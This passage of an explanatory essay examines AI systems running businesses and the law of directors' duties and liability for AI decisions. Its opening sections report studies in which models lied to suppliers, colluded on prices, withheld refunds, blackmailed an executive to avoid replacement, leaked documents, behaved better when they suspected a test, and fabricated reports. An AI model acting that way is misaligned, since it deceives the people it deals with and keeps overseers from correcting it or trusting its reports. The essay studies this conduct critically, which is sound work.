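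A better experiment would run one model many times with and without instructions to tell suppliers the truth and pay every valid refund. The difference between the average balances would show how much money that model gives up by being honest. A one-year run of Vending-Bench costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, so 30 runs of each kind would cost about $6,200. With GPT-6 Astra, at $810 a run, the experiment would cost nearly $50,000, which helps explain why most published comparisons use only five or six runs.

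### Whether the instructions are to blame

The models arguably only did as they were asked. Their instructions told them to do whatever it takes, as a Sky News report carried in Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) points out, and the score counts only money. People bluff at poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives, and a model might reasonably treat Vending-Bench as the same kind of game.

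The wording probably makes misconduct more likely, and few boards would use it. But it can't be the only cause, because GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal without lying. In an earlier Arena test, Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which refunded none. The models' training must account for much of the difference, so a company that gives its AI manager a profit target can't tell from the target alone how the AI will pursue it.

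Clearer instructions can help. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. TechRepublic suggests that companies forbid making false claims to suppliers, coordinating prices with competitors and refusing valid refunds. Such a list would help more with a model like Opus 4.8, which looked for a rule against collusion and went ahead when it found none, than with Fable 5, which had already called price-fixing illegal and then looked for a more acceptable name for it.

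### Company email and the threat of replacement

Pressures other than a profit target can also lead an AI manager to act against the people it works for. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. It also read that he was having an affair.

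Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a separate scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. Some did so even when nobody was threatening to replace them. Instructions forbidding such conduct made it less common but did not stop it.

Anthropic built these scenarios so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal, and an AI in a real company would be unlikely to discover anything as useful for blackmail as the affair. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an AI with access to company email would blackmail anyone. But the general situation is realistic, because an AI that runs a company will read a lot of private correspondence, and the board will eventually discuss replacing it.

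Anthropic later reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its subsequent models did not blackmail anyone in this test. This is progress, but the scenario had become famous by then, and newer models may recognise it. The improvement also did not extend to honesty in general. Opus 4.6, released a few months after Haiku 4.5, lied to suppliers and customers in Vending-Bench.

### Whether models behave differently in simulations

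All these tests may not show how the models would run a real business, because the models often suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it would have paid a real customer, the test makes its behaviour look worse than it would be in practice.

Andon Labs accepts that knowing it was in a simulation often helped Fable 5 excuse its conduct. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the fraud would also have hurt nobody. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that others could most easily detect rather than the misconduct that would do the most harm. Alternatively, its training may have covered this kind of fraud more thoroughly than price agreements between vending machines.

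A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Its conduct may depend on what it thinks the test is for, since a model that thinks it is playing a business game has a reason to win, rather than the reason to behave well that it would have if it believed researchers were checking its ethics.

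Newer models are more sensitive to cues that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this result comes from a single task, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a company that tests an AI manager in an obvious simulation may see it behave better than it usually does.

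Anthropic's own audits are consistent with this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's estimates of deception are too high or too low.

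A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort a test of skill. Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include cheating suppliers and demands for refunds. But a manager that treats every interaction as part of a test will probably run a shop badly, so the model's score may understate how well it could run a real one.

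Andon Labs is unusually well placed to measure the difference, because by December Fable 5.2 was also running Luna, the manager of its gift shop in San Francisco. Luna writes to real suppliers and customers. Researchers could check every price Luna has quoted to a supplier as a competitor's offer against the emails Luna had received, and count the lies by the same rule Andon Labs uses in Vending-Bench.

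## What directors owe the company when they rely on an AI

Directors may use an AI's work, but they remain responsible for the decision. Bana and Julka write that only human directors hold the duties of care and loyalty, however much an AI shapes their discussions. A careless director's liability depends on the jurisdiction. In Delaware, directors who approve a bad deal on an AI's recommendation would probably pay no damages unless they acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest. British and Australian law formally gives directors less protection.

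Suppose a board meets for 35 minutes to approve the purchase of a rival for €400 million. The chief executive presents an AI system's valuation of €430 million. Nobody asks how the system reached that figure, and everyone votes in favour. A third of the rival's sales come from one customer, who leaves eight months later, and the company writes off €150 million.

Courts have had little chance to consider cases in which directors relied on an AI. According to *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026), people gathered and produced the information in every Delaware case so far on directors' reliance on experts.

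### How a court would review the purchase

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court would begin by presuming that the directors had informed themselves, had no improper motive and honestly thought the purchase was good for the company. A shareholder can overcome this presumption by showing, for instance, that the directors had a conflict of interest or did not inform themselves. If the presumption holds, the court will not ask whether €400 million was a sensible price, so directors who prepared well should win even if they overpaid.

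The shareholder's best precedent is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court reproduced in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, and proposed to sell it for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. He had chosen $55 because a buyer could finance that price with borrowed money, and he had no evidence that the company was worth that much. The directors listened to him for 20 minutes, had no documents to study, and approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, before he or any other director had read it.

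The court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them". The high price did not excuse this, since they had no sound valuation to compare it with. The court reached its finding despite the directors' experience, which included four of the five outside directors being chief executives.

The board in the €400 million purchase had a valuation, which Trans Union's directors did not. But if Trans Union's directors had asked Van Gorkom where the $55 came from, his answer would have shown them that they had no valuation. When an AI produces the valuation, nobody in the room may be able to explain where the number came from. Directors who discover this before voting can postpone the vote.

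Even if a court found these directors grossly negligent, they would probably not have to pay damages. *Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware's courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay for breaching the duty of care, according to Open Casebook, which calls it doubtful that the same facts would lead to liability today. The price of directors' insurance rose sharply after the ruling. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and these clauses are now standard. They cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, according to the State of Delaware.

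The clause also does not stop a shareholder from asking a court to block the purchase before it closes. It gives the chief executive who presented the valuation less protection, because Delaware does not let companies excuse their officers from claims that belong to the company itself.

### Whether an AI can be an expert

The directors might argue that they relied on an expert. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, a director who relies on someone else's report is "fully protected" if it meets these conditions:

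1. The director relies on the report in good faith.
2. It comes from an officer, an employee, a board committee or "any other person".
3. If it comes from such another person, the director reasonably believes that the subject is within that person's "professional or expert competence".
4. The company, or someone acting for it, chose that person with reasonable care.

Most American states let directors rely on management and experts in some form, according to *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

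The court in *Van Gorkom* held that the first condition requires "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors should know what assumptions about the rival's customers went into the valuation, but they don't need to know how a neural network works, any more than they need to know how a banker's spreadsheet works. The board in the example never asked about those assumptions, so it would have trouble meeting this condition even if the valuation had come from a famous bank.

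The second condition is the hardest for an AI to meet. Mojica argues that an AI is not an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert who can bear responsibility, and Delaware's general definition of a person does not cover programs. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, concludes that a board has to rely on the humans who use and validate the AI, not on the AI itself. The company that sells the AI is a legal person, but it may be expert in software and know little about valuing companies.

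If courts accepted an AI as a person, a company could measure its competence more easily than a banker's. The company could ask it to value 40 past acquisitions in an afternoon and compare its answers with what happened. The test would also help show that the company chose the system carefully, provided the system hadn't already learned the outcomes from its training data.

Boards could avoid the problem by having a finance director check the AI's valuation and present it as her own, provided she can explain it. An officer's report clearly counts under section 141(e), but the *Van Gorkom* court refused to treat Van Gorkom's talk as a report because he knew so little about the agreement he was describing. A finance director who couldn't explain the AI's figure would be in much the same position. Mojica leaves open whether section 141(e) protects directors when a human expert relies on AI.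 It probably should if the expert would have noticed a serious mistake, but not if a bank has only put its name on the AI's answer, since that gives the directors nothing more to rely on.

Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely on the company's records. This arguably includes relying on stock figures in a ledger that an AI keeps, but it would not include relying on the same AI's opinion of an acquisition.

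Directors who lose the protection of section 141(e) can still win the case, because the shareholder has to prove gross negligence. Bana and Julka report that some scholars want boards to treat an AI's output like advice from outside experts. That change would do little for directors who asked no questions about the valuation, because they would still be relying on it blindly, and directors who questioned it closely would usually win without the change.

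### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the directors had asked what would happen if the rival lost its largest customer. The finance director calculates that the rival would then be worth €310 million, but says the customer's contract has four years left. The board discusses the risk and approves the purchase. The customer then gets out of the contract, and the company loses the same €150 million. The business judgment rule would almost certainly protect these directors, because they knowingly took a business risk, which is part of a board's job.

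The directors need answers to these questions from outside the AI, though, such as from someone who has read the customer's contract. If they ask the system whether it is confident in its valuation, it can fluently defend a wrong number.

Now suppose nobody asked questions, but the finance department had tested the model on 40 earlier purchases. Its valuations were typically within 12% of the right figure, or about €50 million for a company this size. The test shows care in choosing the system, and a board that saw the results had some reason to trust it. But suppose the test also showed that the model overvalued companies with one dominant customer by an average of 35%. Correcting for that would reduce the €430 million valuation to about €320 million. If the directors had this result in their papers and still approved €400 million without discussion, the test would weaken their defence.

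A director who knew about the weakness and kept quiet would be in a much worse legal position, though the other directors' position would improve. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example, in which the chair of a board's technology committee does not tell the board about problems that an audit found in an AI system. The board then approves a wider rollout without knowing about them, and a court could find that the chair did not act in good faith.

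A conflict of interest has the greatest effect on what a director owes the company. Suppose the AI's vendor earns a €4 million fee if the purchase goes through, and one director secretly owns a quarter of the vendor. He stands to gain €1 million from a valuation that supports the deal. That conflict involves his duty of loyalty, so the charter clause no longer protects him.

Under Section 144 of the Delaware Code, such a director has three defences. A majority of the directors without a conflict can approve the transaction after learning the material facts, the shareholders without a conflict can approve it in an informed vote, or the director can show that it was fair. The first defence requires the other directors to act in good faith "and without gross negligence". The short meeting probably had no consequences for the directors in the original example, but here it could deprive the conflicted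 director of this defence even if he had disclosed his stake.

His colleagues would probably still escape liability. In a 2026 merger case, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, dismissed the claims against all the directors except the former chief executive and one other, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) explains. The case involved a secretly negotiated $1.4 million consulting contract. The board's attempts to keep the chief executive out of its discussions had "proved inadequate", but the court treated this as carelessness rather than bad faith.

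### A chief executive who asked ChatGPT

In a recent case, an executive preferred an AI's plan to a colleague's warning. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. In 2025, Krafton's forecasts showed that it might owe about $192 million of this. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. Krafton's head of corporate development warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit.

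Kim then consulted ChatGPT, whose first response was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later produced a strategy that included locking down the studio's access to its publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the recommendations and dismissed the studio's three leaders. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will ruled that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment.

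The court was deciding a contract dispute, so it did not rule on whether Kim breached any duty to Krafton. Asking a chatbot did not itself breach the agreement. But the judge quoted ChatGPT's plan at length, and Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of his chats. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives may have to hand over such chats in a lawsuit, because conversations with an AI may not be confidential in the way legal advice is.

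In the €400 million purchase, a director who asked a chatbot the night before the meeting what might go wrong could use the chat record as evidence of care. But if the answer mentioned the dominant customer and she said nothing about it at the meeting, the shareholder's lawyer could use the same record against her.

### When the AI is already running something

The board itself decided to make the €400 million purchase. If a board instead lets an AI run purchasing or a subsidiary, the harm may come from thousands of decisions that no director saw, and a court will look at how the board supervised the AI.

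The leading case, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), arose from alleged lawbreaking by employees of a health-care company, which led to a four-year government investigation. Chancellor Allen considered a settlement of the shareholders' claims against the directors. In a passage the Delaware Supreme Court later quoted in *Stone v. Ritter*, he wrote that directors are liable for not knowing about such violations only after "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways to fail: having no reporting system at all, or having one and consciously ignoring it. Both require bad faith, which makes them breaches of the duty of loyalty, so the charter clause does not apply.

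In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders' claims proceed because Blue Bell's board had allegedly made no real effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people and forced it to recall all its products, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The shareholders alleged that Blue Bell's food safety problems had been getting worse, yet there was no record that the board had ever discussed them, according to another article on Mondaq.

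Oversight claims against directors still rarely succeed. Courts have called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes. An $8 billion claim over Meta went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against Boeing's directors over the panel that blew out of one of its planes in 2024. Shareholders listed dozens of alleged warnings, but the court found that the board had set up robust reporting, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The board had created a safety committee after two fatal crashes in 2018 and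 2019.

Suppose an AI agent runs an ice cream factory, cuts the cleaning budget, and then writes the board's monthly report on food safety. The board has a reporting system, but it depends on the agent to report on the effects of its own decision. That isn't enough, because an agent can make up what it reports. One at HurumoAI reported user tests that nobody had done. Directors who know this can happen should at least arrange for laboratory results to reach them without going through the agent.

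Matera argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard. Directors should show that someone validated the system, that the board reviewed it regularly, and that there was a way to bring problems to the board. He also identifies a new kind of warning sign, that the monitoring has broken down. If the AI's safety alerts fall from 50 a month to five while customer complaints double, a board that treats the drop as good news may be ignoring a red flag.

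Mojica thinks the law leaves a gap in directors' liability when they rely on an ineffective AI. She imagines that Caremark had used an AI that caught only 40% of illegal payments. Its directors might escape liability because they had a system, however poor, and the AI's failures might be too technical to count as red flags.

Directors' liability depends on what they knew. If auditors planted 100 suspicious payments and the AI missed 60, directors who read the result and did nothing would be in serious legal trouble. If nobody ran an audit, they might be safer, which gives boards an incentive to avoid testing. Matera's version of the rule reduces that incentive, because never checking an AI that guards against a central risk could itself suggest bad faith. Courts have not yet said how much checking is enough.

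### Britain, Australia and South Africa

A British court would assess the €400 million purchase differently, under the Companies Act 2006. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They can take advice, but a director who votes for whatever the AI recommends has not exercised her own judgment. Section 174 requires directors to use the care, skill and diligence that could reasonably be expected of anyone in their role, and holds a director with greater knowledge to a higher standard. A former AI researcher on the board would therefore find it harder to justify not questioning the AI's recommendation than a retired retailer would.

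The standard is ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than the gross negligence Delaware requires. The Act also voids any clause that excuses directors from liability to the company for negligence. But shareholders need a court's permission to pursue a claim on the company's behalf, so British directors are more likely to face a claim after the company has failed.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost about £827 million. Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. Managers in London kept sending him money without finding out why he needed it. In 1999 a judge disqualified three former Barings directors from running companies. He held that directors may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but must keep supervising them and know enough about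 the business to do so.

An AI agent that both buys goods and keeps the only record of its purchases has the same two jobs Leeson had. The judge also said that the amount of supervision needed depends on the circumstances. An agent that can spend €500 a week needs much less supervision than one that can commit the company to €50 million.

Australia's *ASIC v Healey* (2011) is a warning to directors who read only an AI's summary of their board papers. The directors of the Centro property group approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of debt as long-term, although it was due within a year. They had relied on managers and outside auditors, who also missed the mistake. The judge held that the directors should have read the accounts themselves and noticed the mistake, because they knew about the debts. He rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long, because a board can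 control how much information it receives. An AI summary that left out the debts would probably not have excused them either. Australian law protects directors who rely on experts, but only if they have first independently assessed the advice.

South African law similarly expects directors to think for themselves. In the 1980 case *Fisheries Development Corporation of SA v Jorgensson*, the judge said that a careful director may rely on information but has to consider it and use his own judgment. According to Elani Vogel, a forensics specialist cited in *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026), directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the country's business judgment rule. They could then be personally liable under section 77 of the Companies Act. King V, the country's corporate governance code, calls for human oversight of AI and a way to override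 it.

Vogel recommends having human experts check the AI's output before directors see it. In the €400 million purchase, an expert who checked the valuation would probably have asked about the dominant customer. But an expert who has only an hour to review a 200-page valuation gives the board little extra protection against mistakes, even with their name on the report.

### Whether directors could be at fault for ignoring an AI

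As AI improves, shareholders may start to complain that directors did not use it. Suppose a board buys a rival for €400 million on a bank's advice, and it later emerges that a widely used AI would have valued the rival at €290 million.

An American appeals court faced a similar question about radios in 1932. It held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners had fitted radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The case applied the ordinary negligence standard, though, and the business judgment rule gives company directors much more latitude.

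The shareholder would first have to show that the AI was better than the bank at this kind of valuation on the day of the vote. Running a newer model afterwards would prove little, since its training data might include the customer's departure. A better average record would not be enough either, because an AI that comes closer than bankers in 60% of deals is still further off in the other 40%. The shareholder would also have to show that the directors knew or should have known about the tool, and that using it would have changed their decision.

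It would be easier to argue that directors have a duty to consult an AI than a duty to obey it. *Van Gorkom* requires directors to consider the material information "reasonably available to them". If a second valuation from an AI costs €200 and takes ten minutes, a board spending €400 million will find it hard to explain why it didn't get one. The directors could still prefer the bank's figure after reading the AI's valuation, if they had reasons.

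Directors would be wise to write down their reasons for disagreeing with an AI. The company described earlier, which has an AI argue against every deal, will have a written warning about every deal that fails. If the board kept no record of why it disagreed, a shareholder could present a routine objection as a red flag.

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* considers whether refusing even to seek advice about AI could be serious enough to breach the duty to act in the company's best interests. It concludes that if there is no bad faith, a claim under the duty of care would be more realistic. The paper also notes that guidance to the UK Corporate Governance Code refers to boards making sure that management keeps up with technological change. The guidance is not law, but a judge might consult it when deciding what a reasonable director does. For now, companies can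 lose money by adopting AI too early as well as too late, so a board that considered the matter and decided to wait should be safe from such claims.

### How far a board may consider its employees

The best-interests duty also affects what a board may do for the people an AI replaces. Suppose an AI could do the work of 120 customer service staff and save €6 million a year, and retraining half of them for other jobs would cost €1.5 million. Whether the board may pay for the retraining can depend on the country's version of the duty. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares four versions, ranging from putting shareholders first to giving other groups a stronger claim. It places Australia, Ireland and South Africa at the shareholder end, and finds more room for employees' interests in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India.

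Even in Ireland or Australia, the board could pay for the retraining if it believed this would help the company. The company will need experienced people to notice when the AI gives customers wrong answers, and the remaining employees may work better if they have seen the company treat their colleagues well. Courts rarely second-guess such reasons. The board would find it harder to justify spending €4 million to keep 40 people for two years purely for their own sake. India's statute gives a board more support for that choice than a statute that mentions only the company, because it names employees among those whose interests directors must serve.

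None of these versions gives employees much power to make directors consider their interests. Employees can rarely enforce directors' duties, so a board's permission to consider them helps them most when the directors already want to. Replacing an employee with an AI is also not in itself unfair dismissal if the company chose fairly whom to dismiss. The paper refers to an Irish case about a TikTok worker whose monitoring role an AI tool was due to take over.

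Directors have to consider the company's interests themselves. Irish courts normally ask only whether directors honestly believed they were serving the company. If a director never thought about the matter, the court can instead ask whether an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have thought the decision was good for the company. A board that let an AI choose which 120 jobs to cut, and approved the list without discussing it, could face this stricter test.

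## Who answers for harm when an AI made the decision

Someone harmed by an AI's decision can usually sue the company that used it, and the company can't avoid liability by blaming the AI. The claim is harder to win if the law requires proof that somebody intended the wrong, and a successful claimant will recover little if the company has no money. Courts have decided few such cases, and the best known is a small dispute over the price of two airline tickets.

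Suppose the AI that runs a chemical plant cuts maintenance without telling anyone. A tank fails, and solvent reaches a farm downstream. The farmer loses €300,000 of crops, her house needs €50,000 of repairs, and her son spends a month in hospital. She could try to recover money from the company, its directors, the AI's developer or an insurer.

### The company that used the AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline did not allow such requests after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this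 to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. But the decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

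The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but it did not explain how much care would have been enough. An airline can check a chatbot's answers against its refund policy, but a company has no equivalent document for checking a maintenance budget. The farmer would therefore need an engineer to testify that a careful company would have replaced the tank. In some countries she might not have to prove carelessness. Under English law, for example, a landowner who stores something dangerous may have to pay for damage to neighbouring land if it escapes.

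The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state's federation of labor unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it.

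The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company therefore can't argue that the AI cut the maintenance by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the cut. The second argument is similar to the first, and it gets stronger the less predictable the AI is. A court could keep the ban meaningful by asking whether the company could foresee the general kind of harm. For example, a company can foresee that an AI with a cost target may neglect tanks, even if it can't predict which one.

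Since October 2026, Connecticut has similarly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Under both states' rules, claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

### What a company knows and intends

Suppose the AI also hid the leak from the environmental regulator. To convict the company of deliberately deceiving a regulator, prosecutors have to prove what the company knew and intended. A company has no mind, so courts attribute the acts and thoughts of certain people to it.

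American federal courts attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee committed it as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909 in a case about a railway whose managers paid illegal rebates. In 1987 an appeals court went further and combined what several Bank of New England employees knew to establish what the bank knew. British law was traditionally narrower. In 1971 the supermarket chain Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit.

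All these rules start from a human being's state of mind. If only the AI knew about the leak, there is no guilty employee whose dishonesty a court could attribute to the company, and adding together what the staff knew doesn't help. A court could solve the knowledge problem by treating the AI's notes as company records and the company as knowing what they contain. Intent is harder to establish because, even if a note that reads "do not report the leak" looks like a plan, a court would have to decide whether software can have the guilty mind the offence requires.

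Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program that sold at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the seller must have known the buyers were mistaken. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because it could only do what he had written. He had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and the seller won. The court's method doesn't work for a language model, since no programmer chose how it would respond to a leaking tank.

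Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies would avoid the need to prove an AI's intent by presuming that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. That is a sensible way to decide who pays for damage, but it is less suitable for criminal convictions because it would treat a foreseeable side effect as if somebody had wanted it.

Legislatures can also write offences that don't depend on intent, as they often do for pollution and workplace safety. British employers must protect people from the risks of their business as far as is reasonably practicable, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone intended an accident. A regulator using such a law could prosecute the plant's owner for the leak without considering the AI's state of mind.

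### Pricing agents and the Sherman Act

Price-fixing is a harder case because the offence is an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million, or more in some cases, and imprison an individual for up to ten years. Overcharged buyers can sue for three times their loss. Competitors may lawfully charge the same price if each decides on its own, even if they watch each other closely.

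When people agree to fix prices, using software to carry out the agreement changes little about who is liable. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and used pricing software to keep to them.

Suppose two wholesalers let AI agents set the price of bottled water. The agents email each other and agree to charge $3, as models have done in simulations, and no human reads the emails. Saying that they agreed to nothing should be a weak defence for the wholesalers in a civil case, because American contract law already lets programs bind companies to deals that nobody reviewed. If a company must pay for steel that its agent ordered, it can't easily argue that the same agent's promise to a competitor doesn't count. If buyers paid $3 for a million bottles that would otherwise have cost $2.40, they lost $600,000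 and could claim three times that, or $1.8 million.

A criminal case would be much harder. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that criminal charges under the Sherman Act require proof of intent. In price-fixing cases, lower courts generally accept proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement, but neither wholesaler has an employee who did. Prosecutors would look for a manager who saw the emails and let the deal continue, or who suspected the deal and deliberately avoided confirming it. Without such a person, they would have to persuade a court that an AI agent can knowingly join a cartel on its owner's behalf.

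The largest gap in the law arises when the agents never communicate. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), ran simulations in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. Without exchanging messages, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a competitor that undercut them. Buyers lose as much as they would from a cartel, but there may be no agreement for a court to find. Courts have more grounds for finding one if competitors use the same supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. The two sides proposed a settlement in 2025.

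A competition authority could test pricing agents before companies use them. It could run two copies of an agent against each other and see whether prices stay high even when one copy would gain by cutting its price. A company that knew prices had stayed high in the test and used the agent anyway would find it harder to call high prices an accident.

### The directors

The farmer will find it difficult to sue the plant's directors, because they owe their duties of care and loyalty to the company. She would normally have to show that a director personally took part in the wrong. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that directors who cause their company to commit a wrong are liable as accessories only if they knew the facts that made it wrongful. Directors who never heard about the tank are probably not liable, but an operations director who read the inspection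 report and told the AI to carry on could be.

Some laws hold senior people liable without proof that they knew of or intended a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. He had told subordinates to deal with the rats, but he was still liable because he had the authority to make sure that they did. This rule applies mainly to food and drugs. His fine was $250, which would do little to compensate anyone harmed.

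### The developer, and Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about a developer's liability concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). American discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, in the old legal sense of someone who acts for another.

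In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She let him continue with claims that the software put some groups at a disadvantage, which do not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. She treated Workday as a possible agent of the employers because its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

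An agent normally acts under the control of the person it serves, but employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang argues that employers still have enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a decision or end the contract. A right to control counts even if nobody uses it. On this view, a firm that scores applicants is an agent, but one that only stores their applications is not.

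In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants with age discrimination claims to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June she let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in a work history as a sign of disability. She also ruled that California law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

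Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split up the group of age claimants and to reject wider classes. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 claimants. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If the court accepts that comparison, it would seriously weaken the claimants' case, because they have to show that the software made a difference. HR Dive reported that Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring this kind of claim.

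The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. Fellows (2026) writes in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that the case is far from a final decision on the merits and that employers are likely to remain targets of such lawsuits. She advises employers to check which side pays under their contracts with suppliers. *Mobley* has established that a developer may have to defend itself in court over decisions its customers made with its software. The case would give the farmer little direct help, because it depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents.

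### Product liability in Europe

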